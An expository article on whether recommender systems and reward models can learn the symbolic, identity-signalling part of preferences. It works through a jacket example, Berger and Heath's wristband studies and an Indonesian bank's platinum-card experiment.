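# Whether learned preference models can capture social signalling and identity in preferences

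## Functional and symbolic preference, and what a preference model learns

A preference model is a statistical model trained to predict what people will choose or rate highly. Two kinds are widely used. A recommender system ranks items such as songs, posts or products for a user based on past behaviour. A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system, usually a language model, after training on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. Developers use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. Both kinds learn from behavioural data (clicks, likes, plays, purchases, pairwise choices), which show what people did but not why.

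The missing reasons matter because people choose many things partly for what others will infer about them. A commuter who buys a waterproof jacket to stay dry has a functional preference. She wants the jacket for what it does or how it feels to her, regardless of who else has it or sees it. If she pays extra for the same jacket with a mountaineering brand's badge, hoping her colleagues will take her for a climber, she also has a symbolic preference, a wish to own the item for what it conveys about her status, group or character. Her colleagues are the audience, the people who can see her choice or who she believes can see it. Climbers are her reference group, which is the group a person wants to resemble or stand apart from. Choosing the badge is an identity signal, a choice from which observers infer the chooser's group or character. A jacket that people value partly because it marks its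 owner's social rank is a status good.

A purchase can signal identity even when the buyer doesn't intend it to. A climber may buy the jacket purely for the weather, and his colleagues will still conclude that he climbs. A record of purchases that signal identity is therefore weak evidence that the buyers meant to send those signals. Whether a model trained on such records can represent the symbolic part of a preference, and what further data it would need, depends on how functional and symbolic motives produce choices and on what the training procedure extracts from those choices.

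### Display, demand and taste

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen gave display its usual name, conspicuous consumption. He argued that in a small community, where everybody knows everybody's affairs through gossip, visible idleness proves wealth about as well as visible spending. In cities, people are seen in theatres, hotels and shops by strangers who have little besides displayed goods to judge them by. Veblen thought this was why townspeople dressed more fashionably than farmers on the same income. He held that an article could be "useful and wasteful both", in any proportion, and doubted that either element was ever wholly absent. He also did not expect buyers to know their own motives, since carpets and silk hats may begin as display and end up feeling like necessities to their owners. The meaning of the same good can also reverse over time. Livery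 carried some honour when armed retainers wore it, but once only menial servants did, it became a badge of servility that nearly all its wearers disliked.

Harvey Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, brought these motives into the economics of demand. He separated functional demand, which comes from the qualities of the good itself, from nonfunctional demand, which includes the part that comes from other people's consumption or from the price. In the bandwagon effect, demand rises because others consume the good; in the snob effect, it falls for the same reason; and in the Veblen effect, it rises with the price. The bandwagon effect is a case of conformity, choosing an item because others chose it. The snob effect resembles divergence, which means avoiding or dropping an item because a particular group has taken it up. But Leibenstein's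 snob responds to how many people have the item rather than to who they are, as a person who diverges does, and this difference matters a good deal for modelling.

A little algebra shows how a bandwagon gets into sales figures. Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009), in *Some Anomalies Arising from Bandwagons that Impart Upward Sloping Segments*, take *n* identical consumers and write the demand of each as *q* = *f*(*p*) + *c*(*n* − 1)*q*. Here *f*(*p*) is what a person would buy at price *p* if she ignored everyone else, and *c* is how much she adds for each unit that another person buys. Solving for *q* gives

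$$q = \frac{f(p)}{1 - c(n-1)}$$

so that if *c*(*n* − 1) is 0.5, people buy twice what they would buy on the merits. A shop that records sales of 200 cannot tell whether its customers wanted 200 units for themselves, or wanted 100 and bought the rest because of one another. Gisser and colleagues had a different use for the equation. They were defending Leibenstein's view that demand for a bandwagon good still falls as its price rises, because budgets are limited, against a 1991 model by Gary Becker in which a strong bandwagon makes part of the demand curve slope upwards. In their linear version an upward slope needs *c*(*n* − 1) above 1, which makes purchases negative.

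A popular good sells better at a higher price only if observers can learn something from the price. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Bagwell and Bernheim, 1996) derives conditions under which people who want to advertise their wealth pay more for luxury brands that are intrinsically no better than budget brands. These conditions are fairly special, because the effect ordinarily disappears under the single-crossing property, a standard assumption about how buyers' preferences differ.

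The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu moved the question from spending to taste. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys from the 1960s to argue that preferences in music, pictures, food and furniture line up with class and schooling. For instance, a liking for Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* was most common among the highly educated, while *The Blue Danube* appealed mainly to people with less schooling. On his account, upbringing gives people a set of dispositions, which he called a habitus, that lead them to sincerely like what suits their social position. Others who know these associations can infer a person's position from their tastes, even if nobody is trying to impress anyone. This is awkward for the definitions above, because a taste for Bach that persists when nobody else is listening is a functional preference, even if class produced it and observers infer class from it. A music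 service could predict that taste very well, and associate it with education, without any symbolic preference being involved.

### Fitting a recommender and a reward model

The textbook recommender represents each user and each item as a vector, which is a short list of numbers. It scores a user and an item by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results. With two numbers each, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and an item at (0.8, 0.2) have a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per vector. Training starts from random vectors. The program takes a recorded event, compares the score with what happened (1 for a purchase, say, and 0 for an item the user passed over), and shifts both vectors slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions of events.

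Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in these vectors. Items that attract the same people get similar vectors because they are fitted to the same user vectors. A jacket that skateboarders buy will end up near skate shoes even if the word "skateboard" appears nowhere in the data. Its position would be the same whether skateboarders buy it because it survives falls or because it marks them as skateboarders. Modern recommenders also use text, images and the order of events, and replace the dot product with a neural network, but most are still trained to predict the recorded behaviour.

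For a reward model the raw material is a comparison. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The model, commonly a language model whose final layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, assigns each answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work of 1952 on paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

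$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log *P*(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons. If two items have been compared many times and A wins a share *p* of the comparisons, A's best-fitting lead is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Only the lead matters, since adding 10 to every score would not change any probability. Many recommenders use the same formula to train on pairs of items, one that the user clicked and one that she did not.

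So a high score means only that people tend to pick the item. Veblen similarly remarked that whatever a consumer chooses has utility to him because he chooses it, and that whether he chose it for show is a question outside economic theory proper.

### A utility with two terms

To see what the score leaves out, split it. Write the value of item *x* to a person as

$$U(x; a, g) = f(x) + s(x; a, g)$$

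where *f* is functional value and *s* is symbolic value. The symbolic term depends on the audience *a* and on *g*, the people who already have the item. In the simplest version *s* is zero when nobody can see the choice. Putting *U* in place of *r* in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the person picks one item over another in a given social situation.

*g* has to represent who the other owners are, because a head count gets even the direction of the effect wrong. *Status substitution and conspicuous consumption* (Ghiglino and Langtry, 2026) starts from field findings that seem contradictory. Among Americans with the same long-run income, those in states where people of their own race have a higher average income spend less on visible goods. Yet people spend more on such goods when the incomes of their geographic neighbours rise or when other social groups get richer. To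 reconcile these findings, the paper's model combines a benefit from one's own status goods, a benefit from belonging to a group that consumes more of them than the other group does, a penalty for departing from what one's neighbours within the group consume, and a cost.

Their model also shows that the plain sum above is a simplification. In their model the two benefits are substitutes, meaning that an extra status good adds less when one's group has higher standing, so the good's value to its owner can't be divided cleanly into a private part and a group part. The benefit from one's own consumption also combines intrinsic enjoyment with individual status, which *f* and *s* are meant to separate. The plain sum makes the analyst's task easier. If the two terms can't be recovered even when they simply add up, a more complicated relationship is unlikely to make them easier to recover.

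Additive forms have a long record in economics. A preliminary paper by Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, models utility as the money a person keeps plus a term for how her visible spending compares with that of her peers. It tests seven versions of the comparison term against laboratory choices. Participants earned money in a real-effort task and could spend some of it on digital "decals" that their peers could see. The decals paid nothing, so by design they had almost no functional value. Participants' own spending rose roughly one for one with their peers' average spending.

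That regularity fits more than one motive. If people want to be near the average *ȳ*, suffer a loss of *c*(*y* − *ȳ*)² for missing it, and give up a unit of money for each unit spent, their best choice is *ȳ* − 1/(2*c*), which moves one for one with the average. The response is also roughly one for one if people envy each peer who spends more and take pride over each who spends less, with the feeling fading as the gap widens. Freer and colleagues therefore used another pattern to choose between the two explanations. If everyone aimed a little below the average, spending should have shrunk and bunched together over the rounds, but it did not. The envy-and-pride version fitted best. Another of the seven, in which a person cares about the plain difference between her spending and a multiple of the average, makes every level of spending equally good, so no choice could count as evidence against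 it.

Participants also bought decals when their peers were anonymous, though they bought more when the peers could identify them. Some symbolic motives seem to persist in private, so setting *s* to zero when there is no audience is a simplification.

### One audience, many explanations

In econometrics, identification means that data, if plentiful enough, can distinguish between two explanations of the same choices. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it the defining challenge of work with observational data, where the analyst did not set the conditions under which people chose. The two-term utility is not identified whenever all the choices come from one unchanging social situation.

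The argument takes three lines. Fix the audience at *a*₀ and the set of owners at *g*₀. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the probability of choosing A over B then depends on a single quantity, the total lead of A:

$$[f(A) - f(B)] + [s(A; a_0, g_0) - s(B; a_0, g_0)]$$

Adding any amount *k* to the functional value of A and subtracting it from A's symbolic value changes neither the total lead nor the probability of any choice in the record. Infinitely many pairs of functional and symbolic values therefore fit the data exactly as well as the true pair.

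More records give a more precise estimate of the total lead but do not narrow the possible values of *k*. A larger neural network does not help either, because even a model that fitted the data perfectly would leave *k* undetermined. Adding the audience as an input changes nothing if the audience is the same in every record. A designer could still force an answer, for example by assuming that symbolic value is as small as the data allow, but the answer would then come from the assumption. Variation in the audience or in the set of owners does make it possible to determine *k*, provided that it arises for reasons unrelated to the item's other merits.

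### Two jackets

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two jackets. Jacket A has a functional value of 1 and, in public, a symbolic value of 2. Jacket B has a functional value of 2 and no symbolic value. In public, A is worth 3 to the buyer and B is worth 2, so the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. In private, A loses its symbolic value and is worth only 1, so its probability falls to 0.27.

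Then a group that the buyer dislikes takes up jacket A. People who see the buyer wearing it might now assume that the buyer belongs to that group, so its symbolic value falls from 2 to −1. Although its fabric, cut and warmth haven't changed, A is now worth 0 in public. B is still worth 2, so the probability of choosing A is 0.12. In field experiments, students similarly gave up a wristband after another group began to wear it.

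| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | True probability of A | Prediction of a model fitted to the first situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In public | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| In private | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| In public, after the disliked group adopts A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

A model fitted only to the public choices has one score for each jacket and no input for the audience or the other owners, so it predicts the same probability of choosing A, 0.73, in every situation. This is exactly right in the first row. In the other two rows, the model predicts the wrong favourite and overstates the share of buyers who will take A by 46 and 61 percentage points. Ten thousand times as much data from the first situation would shrink the random error in 0.73 a hundredfold but would not make the other two predictions more accurate.

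The public choices fit other splits between functional and symbolic value as well as they fit the true one. If all 3 units of A's value were functional, people would pick it 73% of the time in both public and private. If 2 units were functional and 1 symbolic, they would still pick it 73% of the time in public, but 50% in private. If all 3 were symbolic, the private figure would be 12%.

Retraining on fresh data only partly fixes the problem. With enough public choices from after the adoption, the model's score for A will settle at 2 below B's, and the model will correctly predict 0.12 in public. It will also predict 0.12 in private, where the true figure is still 0.27, because it can represent the change only as A becoming a worse jacket. Until then, a training set drawn half from before the adoption and half from after it yields a prediction of about 0.43, which is wrong in every situation.

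### What "capture" can mean

"Capturing" symbolic preference can mean any of four abilities, and a preference model can have one without the others. People who argue about whether models capture it often mean different abilities.

*Prediction* is the ability to say what people will choose. The usual test holds back some of the data and checks the model's guesses against it. A model of the jacket choices passes as long as the held-back choices were also made in public, because symbolic motives raise A's score just as other motives do. That is enough for many commercial purposes. A shop that will keep selling jackets to the same people, seen by the same onlookers, has little practical reason to care why they buy. Rawat describes a divide between economics, which tries to recover preferences and beliefs from data, and the engineering tradition behind reinforcement learning, which tries to act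 well and mostly takes the objective as given.

*Association* is the ability to represent which groups an item goes with. A recommender's vectors can acquire this as a by-product, as happened with the skateboarders' jacket. Lundy, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed*, looked for something similar in the market for non-fungible tokens, tradable records of ownership of digital items, many of them profile pictures. (One of the paper's four writers works partly for the crypto investor a16z crypto.) They gave a neural network a graph linking 3.76 million wallets to the 10,963 collections whose tokens they held, and trained it to predict the percentile of each collection's lowest asking price. Compared with always guessing the median, using ownership alone cut the error by 15%, and using ownership together with a summary of the images cut it by 23%. The paper labels these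 errors root mean squares, but they exceed 2,000 on a scale of 100, so they are presumably mean squares. If so, the typical error fell by about 8% and 12%.

Lundy and colleagues then edited the graph. When they linked a collection to 100 extra wallets that were rich and whose holdings overlapped widely with those of other owners, the predicted price rose in 99.86% of trials. They take this as evidence of a bandwagon effect, and it does suggest that the network had learned to use the owners' identities. But they measured a wallet's wealth by the prices of the collections it held, so a network that had only learned that rich wallets hold expensive things would also predict a higher price, even if no buyer cared who the other owners were. An association also doesn't show whether the owners attract or put off a particular buyer, since the same group can attract one buyer to jacket A and put off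 another.

*Separation* is the ability to divide an item's value into its functional and symbolic parts. In the jacket example, a model trained on public choices passes the test if it moves from 0.73 to 0.27 when the audience is removed. By the argument about *k*, a model cannot learn to do this from data with a single audience, although it might pass by luck or through a good assumption. Separation matters most when someone uses the scores in a setting unlike the one that produced them, such as picking things that a person will use alone.

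*Tracking* is the ability to follow a change in what an item means. A model can do this late, by retraining after people have abandoned jacket A, or early, by detecting who has started to wear it and predicting how current owners will react. Early tracking requires association and an estimate of how each buyer regards each group. Separation is not enough for early tracking. For example, a model could correctly learn a functional value of 1 and a symbolic value of 2, but store the 2 as a fixed property of the jacket. It would get the private choices right, but would still predict 0.73 on the day after the disliked group started wearing the jacket.

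## Students who dropped a wristband when another group wore it

The jacket that lost its buyers when a disliked group took it up was an invented example, but the consumer researchers Jonah Berger and Chip Heath looked for real cases. In *Where Consumers Diverge from Others* (2007), they asked which kinds of product people use to set themselves apart. In *Who Drives Divergence* (2008), they asked which groups make people give up something they already like. With both answers, a designer would know which items a preference model is likely to get wrong and whose purchases to watch.

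### Hairstyles and dish soap

In a pilot study for the 2007 paper, Berger and Heath asked 51 undergraduates to pick one of three unnamed options in each of 19 product categories. The students knew only that 65% of other students owned option A, 25% owned B and 10% owned C, so picking C meant picking the rarest option. For a favourite CD, 67% of them picked C, compared with 27% for a hairstyle, 10% for power tools and 6% for dish soap.

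Berger and Heath then gave the same task to 201 people from a web panel across the United States. Separate raters scored either how much people express their identity through each category or how much people infer about a person from it. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95, so people seem to signal identity in the same categories that others use to infer it. Berger and Heath averaged the two scores to measure each category's identity relevance. Respondents picked the rarest option 31% of the time in the more identity-relevant categories and 16% in the rest.

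Their explanation is that observers have to explain a choice by the kind of person who made it when it has no obvious practical benefit. A motorcycle jacket covered in spikes is no warmer than a plain brown one, so the spikes must be there for some other reason. In terms of the two-part utility, observers learn most from a choice when functional value can't account for it.

Another group of raters scored the categories on how visible people's choices are. On its own, visibility had almost no relationship with picking the rarest option (a standardised coefficient of 0.05), even though people can only read a signal they can see. Once the regression also included identity relevance, people were less likely to pick the rarest option in visible categories, where they leaned towards the 25% option instead. A recommender that only flagged some products as publicly visible would therefore predict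 poorly where people diverge.

### Ruling out a need for uniqueness

The main rival explanation was an older psychological theory that people have a need for uniqueness. According to this theory, people feel uncomfortable when they are too much like others, and this discomfort is stronger in some people. Berger and Heath did not dispute that this need exists, but they objected that it can't explain why the same people want a distinctive taste in music and are content to use the same dish soap as everyone else.

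To test this, Berger and Heath first had students choose favourites from familiar options, such as five popular musicians or several makes of car. Two or three weeks later, a different experimenter brought the students to a laboratory, where a research assistant pretended to be behind with her data entry and had them help tally old questionnaires. Berger and Heath had made up the questionnaires so that in eight categories, 6 to 8 of the 10 "previous respondents" shared the student's favourite. The students then chose again, expecting to discuss their choices as a group. In the identity-relevant categories, they abandoned 1.11 favourites on average, compared with 0.72 in a control group that had tallied nothing. The students already knew these musicians and cars, so other people's choices could have taught them little about quality.

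The students also filled in a standard questionnaire on the need for uniqueness. After learning that a majority shared their tastes, high scorers abandoned more favourites than low scorers (1.12 against 0.71), but both high and low scorers abandoned more in the identity-relevant categories. The trait and the product category therefore both helped to predict divergence, though with 60 students in all, neither estimate is precise.

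A further study separated the two explanations more cleanly. Berger and Heath asked 123 students and staff to name a close-knit group that they liked. By random assignment, some had to name a group they resembled and others a group they did not. All of them then learned how 100 people, including members of the named group, had chosen:

| Option | People who preferred it | Of whom, members of the named group |
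|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 15 |
| B | 25 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

C was the rarest option, and nearly everyone who preferred it belonged to the group. Leibenstein's snob, who responds only to how many people own something, should have picked C equally often whichever group it was. In identity-relevant categories, participants picked C 38.9% of the time when the group resembled them and 21.1% when it did not. In the other categories, the figures were 20.7% and 12.5%. A model whose only social input was the number of owners could not have distinguished between the similar and dissimilar groups.

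### The wristbands

In 2004 the Lance Armstrong Foundation was selling yellow Livestrong wristbands to support cancer research. Athletes wore them first, and then the wider public took them up. While the craze was growing, Berger and Heath's assistants went door to door in Stanford dormitories, offering a wristband for a small donation. Almost everyone agreed. The assistants sold 38 wristbands in the target dorm and, on the same evening, 38 in a control dorm on the other side of campus.

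A week later they sold 36 more in a third dorm, whose residents had signed up for extra academic activities and were known as the campus geeks. This dorm was across a courtyard from the target dorm and shared its dining hall, so the target students would keep seeing geeks with yellow wristbands, while the control students mostly would not.

Other assistants surveyed the target and control dorms twice, 6 and 13 days after the first sale, so that the academic dorm adopted the wristbands between the surveys. The questionnaire was supposedly about students' attitudes and possessions, and included a question on whether they had worn a Livestrong wristband in the past two days. Between the surveys, the number of wearers fell by 32% in the target dorm and by 6% in the control dorm. Boredom alone should have caused about the same change in both dorms.

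Dislike doesn't explain the difference either. The target students rated their liking for the academic dorm at 0.08 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, which is about neutral. But they rated its members as less similar to themselves (3.0 on a seven-point scale) than members of other dorms (4.31).

The statistical test covered only 36 students, which is few for a result relied on so heavily. Berger and Heath give percentages without counts, but 6 of 19 students in one dorm and 1 of 17 in the other would reproduce both percentages and the reported test result (χ² = 3.78, *p* = 0.05). If those counts are right, Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to numbers this low, gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The students also reported for themselves whether they wore the wristbands. Each condition had only one dorm, so anything else that put the target dorm off wristbands that week would have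 looked like the same effect. Berger and Heath also acknowledge that the wristbands might have felt less special because students saw more of them, regardless of who wore them.

Their other studies varied which group adopted something, but mostly asked people what they would do. In one, 34 students imagined each of 15 groups adopting their own favourite catchphrase, meaning the one the student used. For 14 of the groups, the students expected to use the catchphrase less as a result. They expected a larger drop for groups that other students had rated as dissimilar or had liked less. The groups' social standing made no reliable difference.

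In another study, 132 students estimated what share of a group would have to copy a preference before they gave it up. They would abandon a hairstyle if 54% of business executives, 72% of inner-city teenagers or 71% of Princeton students copied it, but would keep their brand of dish soap even if the entire group switched to it. As Berger and Heath expected, the executives, who were least similar to the participants, had the strongest effect. But the Princeton students, who were most similar, had about the same effect as the teenagers, so similarity can't fully explain the results.

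*Trickle Round Signals* (2020) describes high-status people purposely choosing styles associated with low-status groups to distinguish themselves, so adoption by a lower-status group does not always drive higher-status people away. A model with a built-in rule that low-status owners reduce an item's appeal would sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Choosing in public and in private

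If people diverge to control what others think of them, they should have less reason to diverge when they are alone. Berger and Heath tested this with junk food. Undergraduates read what looked like articles from the student newspaper. Some read that undergraduates ate by far the most junk food on campus. Others read that graduate students did, a group the undergraduates liked but considered unlike themselves. A control group read nothing about junk food.

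The students then went to a different room, laid out like a shop, for an apparently unrelated study. They chose one item from each of nine pairs, such as an apple or a brownie, and took one of their choices home. Some chose alone. Others chose in front of fellow participants, after hearing that another participant would form an impression of them from their choices and then meet them.

In public, students chose less junk food if the article they read said that graduate students ate the most of it (*p* = 0.03). In private, the article made no detectable difference. One would expect this pattern if the article had changed only the symbolic value of a brownie and not its taste. The evidence is again thin, because there were only about 15 students in each condition and the key comparison, whether the article mattered more in public than in private, had *p* = 0.05.

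A later set of experiments, reported in Schneider's *Signaling Ideology through Consumption* (2022), found divergence in private too. Schneider recruited right-wing extremists through German neo-Nazi forums and recorded their choices between everyday products. The products had links to extremist symbols too obscure for most people to notice. One product's name included the word "milk", which the alt-right had adopted as a symbol. Laboratory participants then saw these choices. Some learned that right-wing extremists had made them, and others learned only that the choosers were people from the internet.

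Participants chose in private, and not even the experimenter could see their choices. Those who knew that extremists favoured the product were willing to pay less for it, by 9.7% of its price. In a separate experiment with observers, willingness to pay fell by 14.9% of the average price when a product's customers had undesirable ideologies, but it did not fall when they had low intelligence.

Schneider suggests that people also use their purchases as evidence about themselves, and so avoid a brand that neo-Nazis favour even when nobody will know. That would fit the laboratory participants in Freer and colleagues' experiment who bought decals while their peers were anonymous. The two private results need not conflict, because most people find neo-Nazis repellent, while graduate students are only different from undergraduates. But a model builder who treated private choices as a pure measure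 of functional value would be less likely to be wrong about brownies than about a brand that extremists had adopted.

There appears to be no published direct replication of either of Berger and Heath's papers, which matters because so many of the results are close to the usual threshold of significance. Attempts to replicate related findings have had mixed results. In *Super-Size Me*, Tunca, Ziano and Xu repeated a 2012 experiment in which consumers took larger product sizes as a sign of higher status. The original effect was very large, at about one and a half standard deviations. Their preregistered study of 415 participants found no significant effect, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Self-Expression Cues in Product Rating Distributions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2019 replication of a finding about when people prefer products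 with polarised ratings. Schneider's experiments are the closest later support for the general claim that demand depends on who the other customers are, but they don't make the 32% figure more precise.

### What observers conclude from a taste

All of this assumes that observers draw conclusions from what people like. In *Dissecting Taste Distinction*, Larsen and Jæger (2026) measured how much observers conclude, using a Danish experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They first surveyed 2,998 people, who rated whether they associated tastes in music, food, performing arts, leisure, sport and literature with the top or the bottom of society. They then picked two high-ranking, two middling and two low-ranking tastes in each area.

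A further 5,162 adults then read descriptions of invented 38-year-olds, each with one taste from every area. The descriptions also included a name, an occupation, the father's occupation and a place of residence. Larsen and Jæger randomised all these details. Outside an experiment, opera lovers tend to have more schooling and better jobs, so it is hard to tell which of these impresses people. Here a cleaner was as likely to love opera as a doctor was. Participants rated each person from 1 to 11 on five qualities, and music and food had the clearest effects:

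| Quality rated | Opera or classical music, compared with heavy metal or rap | Caviar or oysters, compared with nuggets or cheeseburgers |
|---|---|---|
| Social rank | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Makes a lot of money | +0.01 | +0.17 |
| Respected by others | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Cultured | +0.27 | +0.19 |
| Fun to talk to at a party | −0.18 | −0.06 |

These shifts are small for an 11-point scale. Occupation accounted for more than 90% of the variation that the analysis could explain in ratings of rank, earnings and respect. Tastes mattered more for how cultured or fun a person seemed, accounting for 31% and 38% of the explained variation respectively. In this experiment, taste in food affected perceived rank more than music did, although Bourdieu had claimed that nothing reveals a person's class as surely as taste in music.

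The last two rows of the table are difficult to explain with any model that gives each item a single prestige score. A liking for opera made people seem more cultured but worse company. Its symbolic value could therefore be positive for someone trying to impress a museum's trustees and negative for someone hoping to be invited to a party. A model would have to represent both who the audience is and what the chooser wants them to believe.

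Larsen and Jæger found little sign that the effects varied with participants' own social position, age or tastes. If that holds elsewhere, a model might learn one shared set of associations and apply it to many observers. But the study took place in Denmark, which has unusually low income inequality, and participants read lists of tastes rather than meeting anyone. A survey at one point in time also can't show how the associations change, which mattered in the dormitories. And because participants only judged other people, the study doesn't show whether people would change their own tastes, for example by giving up opera to seem more fun.

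### What a recommender would have predicted

A recommender with data only from before the academic dorm bought wristbands would have had no basis in the wristbands themselves for predicting that the target and control dorms would behave differently. The students in both dorms were first-years with no particular academic focus, and they had acquired the same item on the same evening. Even if the recommender had predicted the control dorm's 6% decline and applied it to everyone, the reconstructed counts imply a prediction that about one of the target dorm's 19 wearers would stop, whereas about six did.

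Updating the recommender with the new sales could easily have made its recommendations worse. The 36 wristbands sold in the academic dorm raised the total from 76 to 112. A recommender that scores popular items higher would have raised the wristband's score just as the target students were taking theirs off. Berger and Heath similarly criticise standard models of how innovations spread, in which each new adopter makes further adoption more likely.

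To anticipate the drop, the recommender would have needed to know each new buyer's dorm and which students would see one another. The academic dorm bought 36 of the 112 wristbands sold across campus, but that figure was the same whether one was predicting for the target dorm or the control dorm. Within the residence where the target students lived and ate, the academic dorm had bought 36 of 74 wristbands, or nearly half, while in the control dorm its share was zero. The recommender would also have needed some measure of how similar the students thought the two groups were, because a measure of dislike would not have revealed a problem.

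Large platforms already hold some of this information. Researchers at Columbia Business School used more than three million records of Twitter users following brands to study how brand preferences had split along political lines, most noticeably after the 2016 US election. Such records can show a change in who follows a brand, but following a brand is not the same as wearing it in public.

Having the right variable in the database would still not have been enough, because the academic dorm's share of owners was zero for every student in the data until that dorm bought its wristbands, and a model can't learn the effect of something that never varies. The recommender would have needed a history of other items passing from one group to another. That history would have to include adopters who were like the existing owners and adopters who were not, and products like hairstyles as well as dish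 soap, since Berger and Heath's participants responded so differently to each.

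## A platinum credit card with its benefits held fixed

Histories of items passing between groups are hard to collect, but a seller can also find out how much of an item's appeal is symbolic by offering it with and without the symbol. This is easier with a credit card than with a jacket, whose badge usually comes with a particular cut and fabric, because a bank can issue a different card for the same account and keep the services the same. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test with customers of a large Indonesian bank.

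### Two versions of one upgrade

The bank issued classic, gold and platinum cards. A new customer needed an annual income of 500 million rupiah (about $35,500) for a platinum card and 60 million for a gold one. Only about 10% of the bank's card customers qualified for platinum. The platinum card was dark purple, with its name in large letters across the front. It also came with a higher credit limit, airport lounge access and discounts on fashion brands, so a customer could want it without caring who saw it.

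Many, but not all, observers could read the signal. Outside expensive malls around Jakarta, 93 of 113 people correctly said that the platinum card required a higher income than the gold one. Outside a wider range of markets, 59% of 500 people got this right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 71% among those who had a credit card or had seen a platinum one.

In September 2015 the bank tried to telephone 1,260 of its gold card customers and reached 835. Callers offered all of them the platinum services and credit limit for an extra 360,000 rupiah ($26) a year. Some were offered a platinum card, and others a new gold card that looked like their old one but carried the platinum benefits. Callers told everyone that only 10% of customers normally qualified for these services, and everyone who accepted got a new card in the post, so the two versions were equally exclusive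 and involved the same inconvenience. Callers also said that the bank had chosen the customer at random, so that customers would not take the invitation as a compliment. A third group was told instead that they were among the bank's top customers.

| Offer | Customers reached | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum benefits on a gold card | 271 | 13.7% |
| Platinum card, customer chosen at random | 281 | 21.0% |
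| Platinum card, customer among the bank's best | 283 | 23.0% |

The compliment made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.55). Acceptance was 7.3 percentage points higher when customers would get the platinum card (*p* = 0.025). Since the services and the fee were the same, Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this increase to demand for status. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 points.

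In the two-term utility, the gold version keeps *f* but lacks most of the symbolic term, *s*. If all customers were alike, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the utility of the gold offer, which is the benefits less the fee, at 1.84 below that of keeping the old card, and the utility of the platinum offer at 1.32 below it. The symbolic term would be worth the difference, 0.52. The bank could estimate this term by varying the card rather than the audience.

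Bursztyn and colleagues also tried to estimate the dollar value of the card's status. In the benefits-only group, 37.6% of customers had declined after hearing the fee. The bank called them back with a 25% discount, and 9.9% of those it reached accepted. If those it didn't reach would have accepted at the same rate, the discount would have raised take-up by 3.7 points, about half as much as the platinum card did. A rough calibration put the status value at $15.50 a year for the average customer, or about 60% of the fee, though Bursztyn and colleagues call the dollar figure merely suggestive. The bank did not randomise the discount, and some customers might have accepted on a second call without one.

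### Suspicion, colour and a lower threshold

Customers offered the gold version might have doubted that the benefits were the same, or taken offence at getting the benefits without the card. Bursztyn and colleagues had interviewers ask those who declined why. Only 1% doubted the benefits and none reported being offended, while about two-thirds gave the fee as a reason and a similar share said they didn't use their card enough. These answers make confusion about the benefits an unlikely explanation, though people may not readily admit to a bank that they are offended.

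The scripts also differed in tone. Callers described the platinum card as elegantly designed and added, "I'm sure everybody will notice the difference when they see it!" The gold script had no equivalent. Some of the 7.3 points may therefore reflect a better sales pitch or a liking for dark purple. A liking for the color would be a functional preference.

Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge the problem with colour and address it in a second experiment. The bank had recently lowered the income needed for a platinum card from 500 million to 300 million rupiah, and was considering a new "diamond" card with the same benefits as platinum. In March 2016 it described the diamond card to 93 platinum customers with incomes of at least 500 million. Callers told 42 of them, chosen at random, that people with lower incomes could now get platinum cards but not diamond ones. Of those told, 40.5% said they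 would upgrade, compared with 21.6% of the 51 who were not told (*p* = 0.068, or 0.032 after adjusting for customers' characteristics).

Both groups heard the same description of the same card, so a preference for a colour can't explain this result. As with the students and their wristbands, a change in who could own a platinum card was enough to make some owners want something else. But the newcomers here differed in income, whereas social standing had made no reliable difference to the students who imagined other groups copying their catchphrases. A platinum card signals wealth, so poorer owners weaken that signal in a way they wouldn't weaken what a catchphrase signals.

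The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. The sample was small, and the script for the informed group opened with the remark that banks now gave platinum cards "to nearly anyone", which is a strong hint. The diamond card also did not exist yet. So that saying yes would involve some money, callers asked for about $1 towards a formal offer, and everyone who said they would upgrade agreed to pay it. In the first experiment, saying yes meant taking on a real annual fee.

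### What a model could learn from the bank's records

If the bank had never run these experiments, it could still have trained a preference model on ordinary sales of its platinum card. With enough similar offers at the same fee, the model would have correctly predicted that about 21% of such customers accept. It could also have predicted which customers were most likely to accept.

A model trained on the bank's data could not have learned why customers accepted the platinum card. With very few exceptions, gold cards had credit limits of up to 30 million rupiah and platinum cards had limits of 40 million or more. The purple card, the lounges and the larger limit came together, so a model could attribute the card's appeal to any of them. A model that attributed it all to the benefits would predict that 21% of customers accept a gold card with those benefits, but only 13.7% did.

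The model would also have been wrong about the diamond card. If trained on customers who hadn't heard about the lower threshold, it would have predicted that 22% would upgrade, whether or not they later heard, because sales records don't list the people who have just become eligible to buy the same thing.

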